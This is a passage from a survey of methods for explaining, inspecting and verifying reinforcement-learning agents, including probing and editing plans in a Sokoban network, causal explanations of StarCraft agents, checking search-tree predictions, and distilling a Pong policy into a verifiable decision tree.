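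The method is therefore most useful when the agent has experience that the tester lacks. Richens and colleagues hope that supervisors could extract a model from a capable agent in a domain the supervisors don't understand, then use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. But those supervisors are also the least able to confirm that the agent is competent enough for the guarantee to hold.

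The method is also demanding in practice. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 trials, the tester can find each switching point by binary search in about seven questions, or about 14,000 in total. The number of combinations grows with the square of the number of states, so a tester could not cover a game like backgammon this way but could still ask about a few important transitions. The agent must also accept goals that no ordinary task includes, such as succeeding at most seven times out of ten. The tester must be able to name the states in those goals, which is difficult when the agent works from camera images.

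On the other hand, the method doesn't need the agent's activations, labelled examples or a trained probe. It also leaves less doubt than a probe about whether the information came from the agent or the tool, because the algorithm only counts choices.

### Inferring mistaken beliefs

Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, there is always another world, with different transitions, in which the same behaviour would count as competent. A model that makes sense of the agent's behaviour may therefore be wrong about the real environment, though it is a reasonable hypothesis about what the agent believes.

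Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used this idea to study people who control a machine badly. Their method assumes that people act close to optimally given the dynamics they believe in, and are more likely to pick actions with higher Q-values under those dynamics. It also assumes that the observer knows the real dynamics and the reward for each training task. The algorithm searches for Q-values that make the observed actions likely, together with believed transitions that make those Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation.

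Partial identifiability is again a problem. If someone at A moves right on the way to G, an observer can't tell whether they expect to land on B or directly on G. With only one task, a model in which every action leads straight to the target may explain everything the person does. Reddy and colleagues suggest watching the person perform several tasks with different targets, since a single set of beliefs then has to explain all of them. They also suggest assuming the person expects only outcomes that some available action could really produce. Both methods made the inferred beliefs more accurate in simulations where the researchers knew the true beliefs.

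Inferred beliefs about the dynamics can also make IRL more accurate. A standard IRL algorithm learned the wrong rewards from simulated users' mistakes when it assumed they understood the real dynamics, but it recovered accurate rewards when it used the inferred beliefs instead. An algorithm that tried to infer beliefs and rewards together did much worse, which is why the method needs some tasks whose rewards the observer already knows.

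Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander. Most crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The algorithm, which could adjust seven of the game's physical settings, found that the players' actions would have made more sense in a slower game. The researchers used this result to build an assistant. For each key press, it worked out where the player expected the craft to go, then chose the action that would bring the craft closest to that point in the real game. With the assistant, players crashed less and landed successfully at a significantly higher rate. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

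Better landings show that the inferred model is useful, but not that it matches what the players believed. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard. A tester could check what a trained agent believes by asking it either-or questions about individual transitions, if it accepts goals of that kind. An agent that believed in the slower physics would switch answers at the wrong points, but slow reactions alone might not cause that error.

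## Reading and changing the plan inside a Sokoban agent

Good choices alone don't show that an agent plans, so *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks inside a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The paper concludes that the network plans, although nobody gave it a model of the game or a search procedure.

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner isn't a target, the player can no longer win the level, though this may not be obvious until many moves later. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets.

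The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and carries them over from one move to the next. The network runs three rounds of updates, called ticks, before each move. Each update mostly combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Researchers call this actor-critic agent model-free because it has no output that predicts the next state. After 250 million training steps, Bush and colleagues' agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

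In this work, an agent counts as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The method has three steps: finding the plan, watching it form, and changing it.

### Looking for a map of arrows

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might store its plan as a map, with an entry for each square. They defined two concepts. One gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the other gives the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either label can also be "never". If the agent is going to push a box right twice and then down, the map of box pushes has "right" on two squares, "down" on the third and "never" everywhere else. They got the correct labels by letting the agent finish each episode and recording what it did.

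They then trained linear probes to predict a square's label from the 32 numbers stored there. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself. Most squares are labelled "never", so they used macro F1, which scores each of the five labels separately and averages the results. Each label's score counts both false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives the range of macro F1 over the three layers, calculated by averaging the scores they report for each label.

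| What the probe reads | Agent's moves | Baseline | Box pushes | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| A 3-by-3 patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

A probe on one square's activations does far better than a baseline that sees nine squares of the board, so the network must have gathered information from elsewhere and stored it at that square. The probe also beats a one-square baseline, but that is easy because a single square doesn't show where the other boxes and walls are. The probes' scores rose early in training, so they don't come from the architecture alone.

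The researchers also tested whether the network stores a list of future moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes for the agent's action up to ten steps ahead did only modestly better than their baseline, even though they read a whole layer and had 64 times as many weights. The plan seems to represent routes but not when the agent will take each step.

### Watching the plan form

Applying the probes after every tick shows how the map develops. In one level, the decoded plan first had a box going down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box and target. A few ticks later, the plan had a longer route for the box. In other levels, the plan first had two boxes going to the same target, then had one of them going to a different target.

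Routes often grew forwards from a box or backwards from a target until they met, and several grew during the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search, which is efficient when both ends are known, as they are in Sokoban. They chose these examples by eye, mostly from levels they had designed to make the plans easy to see, so these don't show how often the network works this way.

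Thinking time provides more systematic evidence. The researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of an episode, which gave the network 15 extra ticks of computation. The plan decoded from the network then became a better predictor of the agent's later actions.

In another set of specially built levels, the agent starts beside a box, with a target just beyond it at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward but blocks the way to another box at the far end. The agent solved at least half the levels without any extra thinking steps when the corridor had length 2, but needed two at length 10 and three at length 14. This fits a search that spreads back from the far end of the corridor and takes longer to reach the mouth when the corridor is longer.

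Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their DRC agent sometimes gave itself this extra time by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs reward. At the start of these circles, the F1 score of the decoded box plan was 51%, compared with 68% at matching times in other episodes. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the same number of steps instead of circling, it then took the same path as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Most of the circles therefore seem to be a way of waiting.

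Their probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance, but they left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming. As a warning, the decoded plan would therefore be least reliable at the start of a level, when a single bad push can already make the level impossible.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues edited the map to test whether the agent uses it. A probe has 32 weights for each label. Adding the weights for "right" to the 32 numbers at a square should make the network treat that square as "right".

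The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added "never" to squares on the short route. They also added a direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or box had moved that way. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with edits that used random weights of similar size.

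| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random | Box's route | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits are a rough baseline because they used only five sets of random weights, and success rates varied enormously between sets. Leaving out the "never" edits also made the method less successful, especially for the agent's own route, so part of the effect comes from closing off the short route. Still, the edits marked only the first square of the long route, and in the published examples the network filled in the rest.

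The edits could also help the agent. In 200 levels similar to the corridor test, it failed unless it had extra time to think. Adding the correct arrow at one or two squares let it solve many of these levels without the extra time.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise edit on hard levels from a standard collection and counted how often it changed a single move as intended. Editing the box map worked 49.3% of the time for a given direction, and 82.5% of the time if any of the three alternative directions counted, leaving out moves that would obviously ruin the level. The figures for the agent's own map were only 7.1% and 20.7%. After they stopped editing, the agent usually found a better plan and followed that instead. Control over the agent on ordinary hard puzzles is therefore much weaker than one would expect from the 98.8% figure, and the box map appears to be the more important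 of the two.

### From probes to the network's weights

Probes can pick up numbers that the agent doesn't use, so in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) instead inspected the network's 96 channels one by one. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers across the whole board. They found 59 path channels, which show where boxes or the agent will go. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right.

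To test this, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recalculate them from the current board. The rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Editing the box channels changed the agent's move in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for the earlier probe. Editing the agent's own channels changed its move in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe, so the probes had evidently missed some of the information that affects the agent's moves.

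Once the researchers could read the plan, they could see how the weights build it. When the plan has a box being pushed right from one square, one group of weights raises the "box right" channel on the next square to the right, where the box will arrive. This extends the path by one square. Another group extends paths backward from the targets. Weaker connections between channels let a path turn when it can't continue straight.

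Walls produce negative values. The same weights carry these values back along the path until the path fades and another route can take over. When the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive, the network planned its path straight through the wall. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other and only the stronger one stays active. Cutting the connections between two such channels left both routes active.

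This confirms the two-way search that Bush and colleagues had described from pictures. The network also holds competing routes at the same time and has a mechanism for picking one. This revises the group's own earlier paper, which reported, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and choose between them.

The researchers also used their account to repair a failure. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and its paths faded out on much larger ones. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers found the same kinds of weights, and the same competition between routes, in four more networks they had trained separately.

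### Does the agent predict consequences?

Being able to read and edit a plan shows that the agent has one and acts on it, but not whether the agent evaluates the plan by predicting what will happen. Suppose a network that walks the corridor from A to G stores an arrow at each cell, including "right" at A and B, only because those moves earned reward in training. A probe would find the arrows, and reversing the one at B would send the agent back to A, even if the network had never calculated where any move leads.

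The Sokoban results are evidence of more than stored arrows, which wouldn't help on a new board because the right direction depends on walls and boxes several squares away. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route in the middle of an episode, the plan changed to go around it in all five of their examples. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent resisted edits that would have pushed a box against a wall when the box later had to leave it. The best evidence is that the weights encode where a push takes a box, and that the path went through a wall once the signal for "blocked" was reversed. Unlike the theorem about general agents, these results let us see part of a transition model in use.

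It is only part of one, though. The network extends routes square by square, and none of these studies reports a representation of the whole board as it would look several moves later. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five examples. They also showed the network boards with no agent, where no box could ever move, and it still drew routes from boxes to targets. The network never saw such boards in training, but the result suggests that it is joining boxes to targets more than forecasting what will happen.

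There is less evidence that the agent compares plans by the reward they would bring. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and didn't find one. The later paper argues that the path channels resemble Q-values, because positive and negative information travels along them. But the channels' activity doesn't decrease as the route gets longer, even though every step reduces the reward. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that one joins up first, and the researchers were able to use this to make it choose a longer one.

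They nevertheless call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a term for a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and say that this settles whether such agents exist. Whether the agent qualifies depends on how much the term requires. The agent searches for workable routes and drops blocked ones. This meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, but it doesn't clearly meet the 2024 paper's definition of search, which requires the system to select the plan with the highest value.

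### Other networks and other games

Bush and colleagues repeated their tests on two DRC networks of other sizes, including one with a single tick per move, and on a ResNet, which carries nothing over between moves. All three seemed to have similar maps. In the ResNet, the box plan improved from layer to layer up to about the tenth of 24, and edits worked best in the first layer, even though the probes were more accurate in later layers. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the probing method to another family of recurrent Sokoban networks. A shallower network started with a worse plan than a deeper one but caught up over the next few moves and solved almost as many levels.

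In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' question, but not their results. On average, the teams rediscovered 8.33 of 11 findings. They did better on the probing results than on the interventions, and missed the two-way search. The replication is weak because Chung also worked on the original study, and the AI models could have seen that study in training. But other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19% of the findings, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result.

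There is little evidence from other games. In Mini PacMan, Bush and colleagues found little sign of the map of agent moves that had worked in Sokoban. Probes did better at predicting which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but they call these results very preliminary and report no interventions. *HRM-Agent* (2025) studied a different recurrent agent in mazes with doors that open and close. The agent's internal state settled faster when it could carry over the state from the previous move, and shifted further when the maze had changed. A stored path to the goal would have these effects, but so would other kinds of memory.

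Sokoban suits this kind of analysis unusually well because the DRC's activations are laid out like the board, a push affects only nearby squares, the game is deterministic, and there are obvious places to start searching from. A language model has no such grid to guide the choice of concepts. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that methods based on directions in a language model's residual stream worked for recalling facts but failed for planning. If a probe finds no plan in a language model, the model may still have one in a form the probe can't detect.

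## Explaining and testing strategy-game agents through their transition models

Researchers had to extract the Sokoban agent's knowledge of pushes and walls from its weights. For strategy games, they have more often built a separate, readable model of the game and used it to explain the agent's moves. Other agents plan with their own learned transition model, and a tester who can read the model's predictions can check them directly.

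### The action influence graph

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) wanted to answer "why?" and "why not?" questions about an agent that plays StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build structures, train soldiers and try to destroy their opponent. They simplified the game to four actions (build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines, attack) and nine variables, such as the number of workers or barracks. The agent was model-free.

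An action influence graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable affects another. Each arrow is labelled with an action, because the effect occurs only when the agent takes that action. For example, arrows labelled "train marines" lead from barracks and supply depots to the number of soldiers, because barracks produce soldiers and supply depots limit how many a player can have. The arrows eventually lead to the variables that earn reward, which are destroyed enemy units and buildings.

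People draw the arrows by hand, but the method estimates the sizes of the effects from data. It stores each step of play while the agent trains, and fits a regression equation for each variable and each action that affects it. A step in which the agent trained marines updates only the equations for that action.

To answer "why build a supply depot?", the method follows the arrows from supply depots to soldiers, then to destroyed units and buildings. If the chain is long, it keeps only the variable the action changes first, the last variable before the reward, and the reward.

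### "Why not build barracks?"

In one example from the paper, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers, and has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The method works as follows:

1. It finds the chain for the chosen action: supply depots → soldiers → destroyed units and buildings.
2. It finds the chain for the rejected action: barracks → soldiers → destroyed units and buildings.
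3. It constructs a state in which building barracks would have been the better choice. This state has 3 supply depots, and the other numbers are the same.
4. It compares the two states and keeps only the difference, which is 1 supply depot against 3.
5. It puts the result into a sentence template. The answer is that building a supply depot is more desirable, to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

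The agent has one supply depot and needs three. Those numbers would be the most useful part of this answer, but the published sentence omits both. The source of the three is also unclear. By the paper's definition, the equations predict only the variables that come after barracks in the chain, which do not include supply depots. The paper refers to an optimal value for supply depots without deriving it.

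A more basic problem is that the equations describe the game, not the agent. They can show why another supply depot would be useful, but the agent may have built it for some other reason. Madumal and colleagues tested whether the equations matched the agent's behavior by using them to predict its next action, assuming it would pick the action with the largest predicted effect. Linear equations were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II. In five standard test tasks, the best type of equation for each task was right 57% to 86% of the time.

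### What an action makes possible later

To study how people explain an agent's behaviour, the same four researchers then collected 240 explanations from 30 people who had watched the StarCraft agent. Many of the explanations referred to a later action that the current one would allow. For example, the agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

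*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a later action, called the distal action, to the explanation of the current one. A recurrent neural network trained on sequences of play predicts which later action depends most on the current one. For example, the explanation for training marines is that it enables an attack, which serves the goal of destroying units and buildings.

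The method also trains a small decision tree to imitate the agent and draws its explanations from the tree instead of the equations. In one example, the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot. The tree selects a supply depot when the agent has at most five soldiers and more than two barracks. To answer "why not build barracks?", the method slightly changes the numbers of soldiers and barracks until the tree's output changes, which happens at 1.99 barracks. Although the real number of barracks must be whole, this result means that the agent already has plenty.

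This reason is based on the agent's choices, and the tree matched 97.4% of them in StarCraft II but only 72.8% in Lunar Lander. However, the method then removes any reason that is not in the hand-drawn causal chain for the action. This step could hide the agent's reaction to something irrelevant, which an auditor would want to know about.

### Did people understand the agent better?

Madumal and colleagues tested the original graphs on 120 people, divided equally among four conditions. Participants watched five short clips of the agent and could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next move. A correct prediction scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong prediction scored 0.

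| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Action influence graph | 10.9 |
| More detailed graph | 10.2 |
| Relevant variables only | 9.0 |
| None | 8.5 |

People without explanations had learned little, since someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8. People who saw the simple graph did significantly better than those who saw no explanation and those who saw a list of relevant variables, but those who saw the detailed graph did not. With "I don't know" counted as wrong, people who saw the simple graph got about 5.5 of the 8 predictions right, and people who saw no explanation got 4.2.

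Participants rated the simple graph as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the list of variables. They did not report understanding the agent significantly better, even though they predicted its moves better. Their trust in the agent did not differ significantly between conditions either. This is not necessarily a failure, since someone who understands a poor player better should perhaps trust it less.

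The study of distal explanations had 90 participants and three scenarios built with StarCraft II. Each participant saw all three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation in each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an opponent | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

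Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the building task. Causal explanations outperformed no explanation only in the fighting scenario, and only in one of two statistical tests, so the earlier result looks fairly fragile.

In the building task, participants had to choose their own next action instead of predicting the agent's. A distal explanation names an action that will soon be possible, so it may have come close to telling them what to do. The building task was also the only one in which people rated distal explanations significantly higher on all four measures of quality. The study did not measure trust.

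### Learning the graph from play

Saulières identifies the hand-drawn graph as the main shortcoming of this approach. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, instead used statistical tests to find the links. In a StarCraft task where the agent earned 1 for each new marine, the tests showed that barracks require a supply depot and that marines come from barracks. They showed no link between workers and money, although workers gather the minerals that pay for everything, because the agent had not experimented enough with building workers for the link to appear in the data. The agent also trained on the resulting causal model, so the missing link may partly explain why it neglected workers.

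*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) argues that attaching actions to the arrows works badly when a player controls many units at once. An arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base, for example, adds nothing to what a viewer can already see. Its graphs instead link the number of units of each type on each side. For each pair of variables, a regression estimates how a change in one would affect the other, with the remaining variables and the game time held fixed. The method keeps a link if the central 95% of the estimates fall on one side of zero.

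They tested it in MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research. In the paper's main example, the graph shows that ranged and heavy units both reduce the enemy's heavy units, and that making more of one leaves the agent with fewer of the other. But the link between the agent's own ranged and heavy units disappears from the overall graph when the threshold rises from 95% to 99%. Even at 95%, that graph has no link from the enemy's barracks to its heavy units, although only barracks can produce them, so a missing link doesn't mean there is no effect.

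Eight experienced strategy-game players predicted what would happen next in MicroRTS. They gave eight correct answers out of eight with the graphs, and four out of eight with earlier states and feature attributions instead. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory. The players also rated the graphs highly for trust, but they didn't rate the alternative, so the two can't be compared on trust. The researchers add that the graphs are a substitute model of the agent's behaviour, not a description of its internal reasoning.

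All these graphs rely on records of play, where two things can change together without one causing the other. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add small random changes to the agent's actions and measure the effect on its total reward. They look for a single summary of the episode that accounts for the effect. One policy for swinging up a pendulum worked better clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. A simulated table-tennis robot earned less when it swung its arm forward too early. The researchers have not tried the method on strategy games, where actions are discrete choices that can't be shifted slightly. They suggest it could be adapted.

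### What would have happened that time

A "why not?" question can be about what usually happens or about one particular occasion. Even perfect transition probabilities may not be enough to answer a question about one occasion. Suppose an agent can walk or run along a corridor, and each fails half the time because of wet patches on the floor. In one corridor, the patches that stop a walking agent also stop a running one. In another, running succeeds exactly when walking would fail. The transition probabilities are the same in both corridors, but if the agent has just walked and slipped, running would have failed in the first and succeeded in the second.

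*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that world models trained only on real transitions cannot answer such questions by themselves, however much data they have. For cases where the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, the paper approximates the answer by adding the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions to the actual outcome.

For example, a model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres east if it steers east and 10 metres north if it steers north. The boat steers east, but a current also carries it 3 metres south. If it had steered north, the same current would have left it about 7 metres north of its starting point. On four simulators, correcting the predictions in this way raised the share of variation they explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. An opponent in a strategy game is a harder case because it may respond differently to a different move.

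Kori and Russo (2026) treat this as part of a wider problem in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*. They argue that a useful world model must capture how things interact as well as generate likely futures, and they examine when data can determine the model's parts.

### Changing the world until the move makes sense

An agent may surprise an observer who is wrong about the environment. Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, try to find the observer's mistaken belief. In their main example, a taxi drives away from its passenger, and the observer doesn't know that it needs fuel. The explainer first lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but it still goes the wrong way. The explainer then removes the need for fuel, and the retrained taxi heads straight for the passenger, so the observer was probably surprised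 because they didn't know about the fuel.

These changes, called model transforms, can remove a condition for an action, ignore one of its effects, or make a random outcome certain. The method searches for the smallest set of changes that makes the agent act as the observer expected. This is slow because each candidate environment requires more training. A faster version starts from the policy already trained and tests groups of changes together. In one environment, the basic search took more than seven times as long. Across the single-agent environments, the faster version still reproduced at least 84% of the expected actions on average.

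The experiments covered 12 environments but had no human participants. The "observer" was a planning program with some information missing, so the available transforms could usually represent its mistaken belief. They might not represent a real person's mistake, and several changes could produce the same behaviour. For example, a very large fuel tank would also send the taxi straight to its passenger. Retraining alone can change an agent's behaviour, so an explainer should check that the surprising move still appears after retraining in the original environment.

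*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to generate a picture of the environment in which the agent would have done what the user wanted. It uses a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action. In the test, an agent had to make coffee in a game resembling Minecraft, but someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Of the 70 participants, those who saw the generated pictures identified the problem 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the recordings. Guessing would have succeeded about 6% of the time.

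The researchers deliberately trained the agent in a single unchanging environment, which made its expectations unusually easy to picture. The pictures improved participants' understanding of the agent. Participants who saw them were also more satisfied and trusted the agent more, but the extra trust is harder to justify because they had watched it fail in all four scenarios.

### Testing the predictions inside a search tree

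In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that uses its own transition model to choose moves. It plays Tug-of-War, a two-player game built on StarCraft II. The game has two lanes, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, the players spend money on buildings that produce soldiers, which march towards the enemy and fight automatically. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If no base is destroyed within 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

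Before each round, the agent builds a tree of possible futures two rounds deep. One learned component selects promising moves, another predicts the state after each pair of moves, and a third estimates the probability of winning from that state. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against various model-free opponents, but this doesn't show whether its predictions make sense.

The researchers therefore let testers write rules that the predictions should obey, then search a database of the agent's trees for violations. There are three types of rule:

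- Static rules concern one state. For example, a unit can't be on the field if its owner has no building that produces it.
- Transition rules compare a state with the next one. The health of a base, for example, can never increase.
- Symmetry rules compare a prediction with the prediction for a mirrored state. Swapping the two lanes should simply swap the result.

The agent's developers tried this on a game it had lost, which contained 103,520 predicted transitions. In about a quarter of them (26,540), the health of one enemy base rose by more than five points. The agent also predicted a type of soldier called an immortal in 663 states where no building could have produced it. Of these errors, 611 occurred at the last decision before the agent lost. The developers suspect the agent had too little experience with immortals, which it rarely bought.

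After a half-hour tutorial, seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement learning course then wrote their own rules. Of their 126 rules, 98 followed from the game's rules, 12 described things that should usually be true, and 16 were wrong. About two-thirds of the usable rules were not adapted from the examples the students had seen. One student wrote that an agent whose base has been destroyed in a lane should have no chance of winning in that lane. The agent's value estimates broke this rule.

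The agent uses these predictions to choose its moves, so there is no question of fidelity, as there is with a causal graph fitted afterwards. The check is also exhaustive for the recorded trees, but it covers only the situations in those games. A prediction can also obey every rule and still be wrong. For example, predicting that a healthy base will immediately collapse doesn't violate the rule that health never increases. The trees also leave out moves that the agent discarded early, so rules about their contents can't reveal that it overlooked a good one.

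The number of violations is a poor measure of how serious the faults are. In one example, a rise in health from 1,991 to 1,994 counts as a violation, although the developers' five-point margin would have excluded it. If the model overestimates the enemy's health by the same amount after every move, the agent may still choose the best move. Lam and colleagues did not test whether correcting any of the faults would have changed the agent's moves or saved the lost game. Their study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the students would have found fewer faults if they had searched the trees without rules.

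Finally, the method requires states that people can read. It can't test agents such as MuZero, which searches through learned internal codes, because no existing method could reliably translate those codes into things a rule can mention, such as buildings or the health of a base.

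## Turning a Pong policy into a decision tree

Policy distillation copies a network's policy into a form that people can read and software can check. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which copies a neural policy into a decision tree. Saulières lists 17 works that copy policies into trees, and several later methods build on VIPER. Other methods copy the policy into a program, as *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) did for a simulated racing car.

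A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, the first question might be whether the ball is above the paddle, and the next might be about the ball's speed. The answers lead to a leaf, which gives the action (up, down or stay). Each question and each leaf is a node.

### Why copying recorded actions fails

The obvious method is to record the network's games and train the tree to predict the network's action in each recorded state, but the resulting tree recovers poorly from mistakes. A good player's paddle is nearly always close to where the ball will arrive, so the recording contains few examples of a paddle badly out of position. Once the tree falls behind the ball, it is in states that the network never visited, and its choices there are little better than guesses.

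*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that if the copy makes a mistake with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes in T steps. Suppose ε is 0.001 and a game lasts 100 steps. In the worst case, one mistake makes every later action wrong too, so the expected number of mistakes is about 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or 5. If the copy always recovered at once, the expected number would be 0.1.

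Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger:

1. Record the network's play and train a first copy on it.
2. Let the copy play, and record the states it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.
3. Look up what the network would do in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to the earlier data, train a new copy, and repeat from step 2.

The data gradually come to include the situations that the copy's actions lead to. If a single mistake loses a limited amount of reward, the total reward lost then grows in proportion to T instead of T². The method needs an expert that can answer thousands of queries, which is easy when the expert is a network. However, the network may choose poor actions in states that were rare in its training.

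### Giving more weight to costly mistakes

A small tree can't match the network everywhere, and DAgger treats all mismatches alike. VIPER gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

which is how much worse the worst action is than the network's choice. Here are two invented states from Pong, where winning the point is worth 1 and losing it −1.

| State | Q(up) | Q(stay) | Q(down) | Weight |
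|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball moving away | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Ball about to pass above the paddle | 0.50 | −1 | −1 | 1.50 |

VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights. If both states are equally common in the data, VIPER draws the one where an error loses the point 150 times as often as the other. A tree that can add only one more question will then probably use it on that state.

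The weight depends on the worst action, even when the tree is more likely to make a smaller mistake. If staying were worth 0.49 when the ball is about to pass, the weight would still be 1.50, although choosing "stay" instead of "up" would lower the value by only 0.01. For networks that output action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability instead. This assumes that the probabilities differ most when the choice of action matters most.

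Bastani and colleagues proved that weighting by Q-values gives a better guarantee than DAgger's, but the proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so the evidence for trees is experimental. To reach the maximum score of 21 in Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, they needed 127 and 3,459 nodes respectively. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

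### What Bastani and colleagues proved

They also tested VIPER on a toy version of Pong and on cart-pole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Both the network and the tree achieved the maximum score in all three tasks.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Maximum score | Property proved for the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 points | Small input changes don't alter its action in five chosen states |
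| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 steps | It never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 steps | The pole stays up for ten steps, under simplified physics |

The Atari Pong tree takes as inputs the position and velocity of the ball and the position and motion of its own paddle, rather than the screen image. The researchers had no model of the game's dynamics, so they couldn't prove anything about winning. Instead, they calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed. This distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 across five random states, but even a large distance doesn't show that the action is a good one.

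Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall, and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle at the bottom. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so a ball that starts in the upper half either returns there or is lost within 40 steps. If the tree returns the ball from every such start, it never loses, because each return leads to another such start.

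The researchers expressed the game and the tree as linear inequalities, then used an automatic solver to search for a starting state from which the paddle misses the ball. Although the tree had played perfectly in tests, the solver found a failure near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moves back and forth and can miss. One fix added a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action. A separate fix lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. The solver proved that no failures remained after either fix. These proofs cover the repaired tree and the game with the longer paddle, but not VIPER's original tree in the original game.

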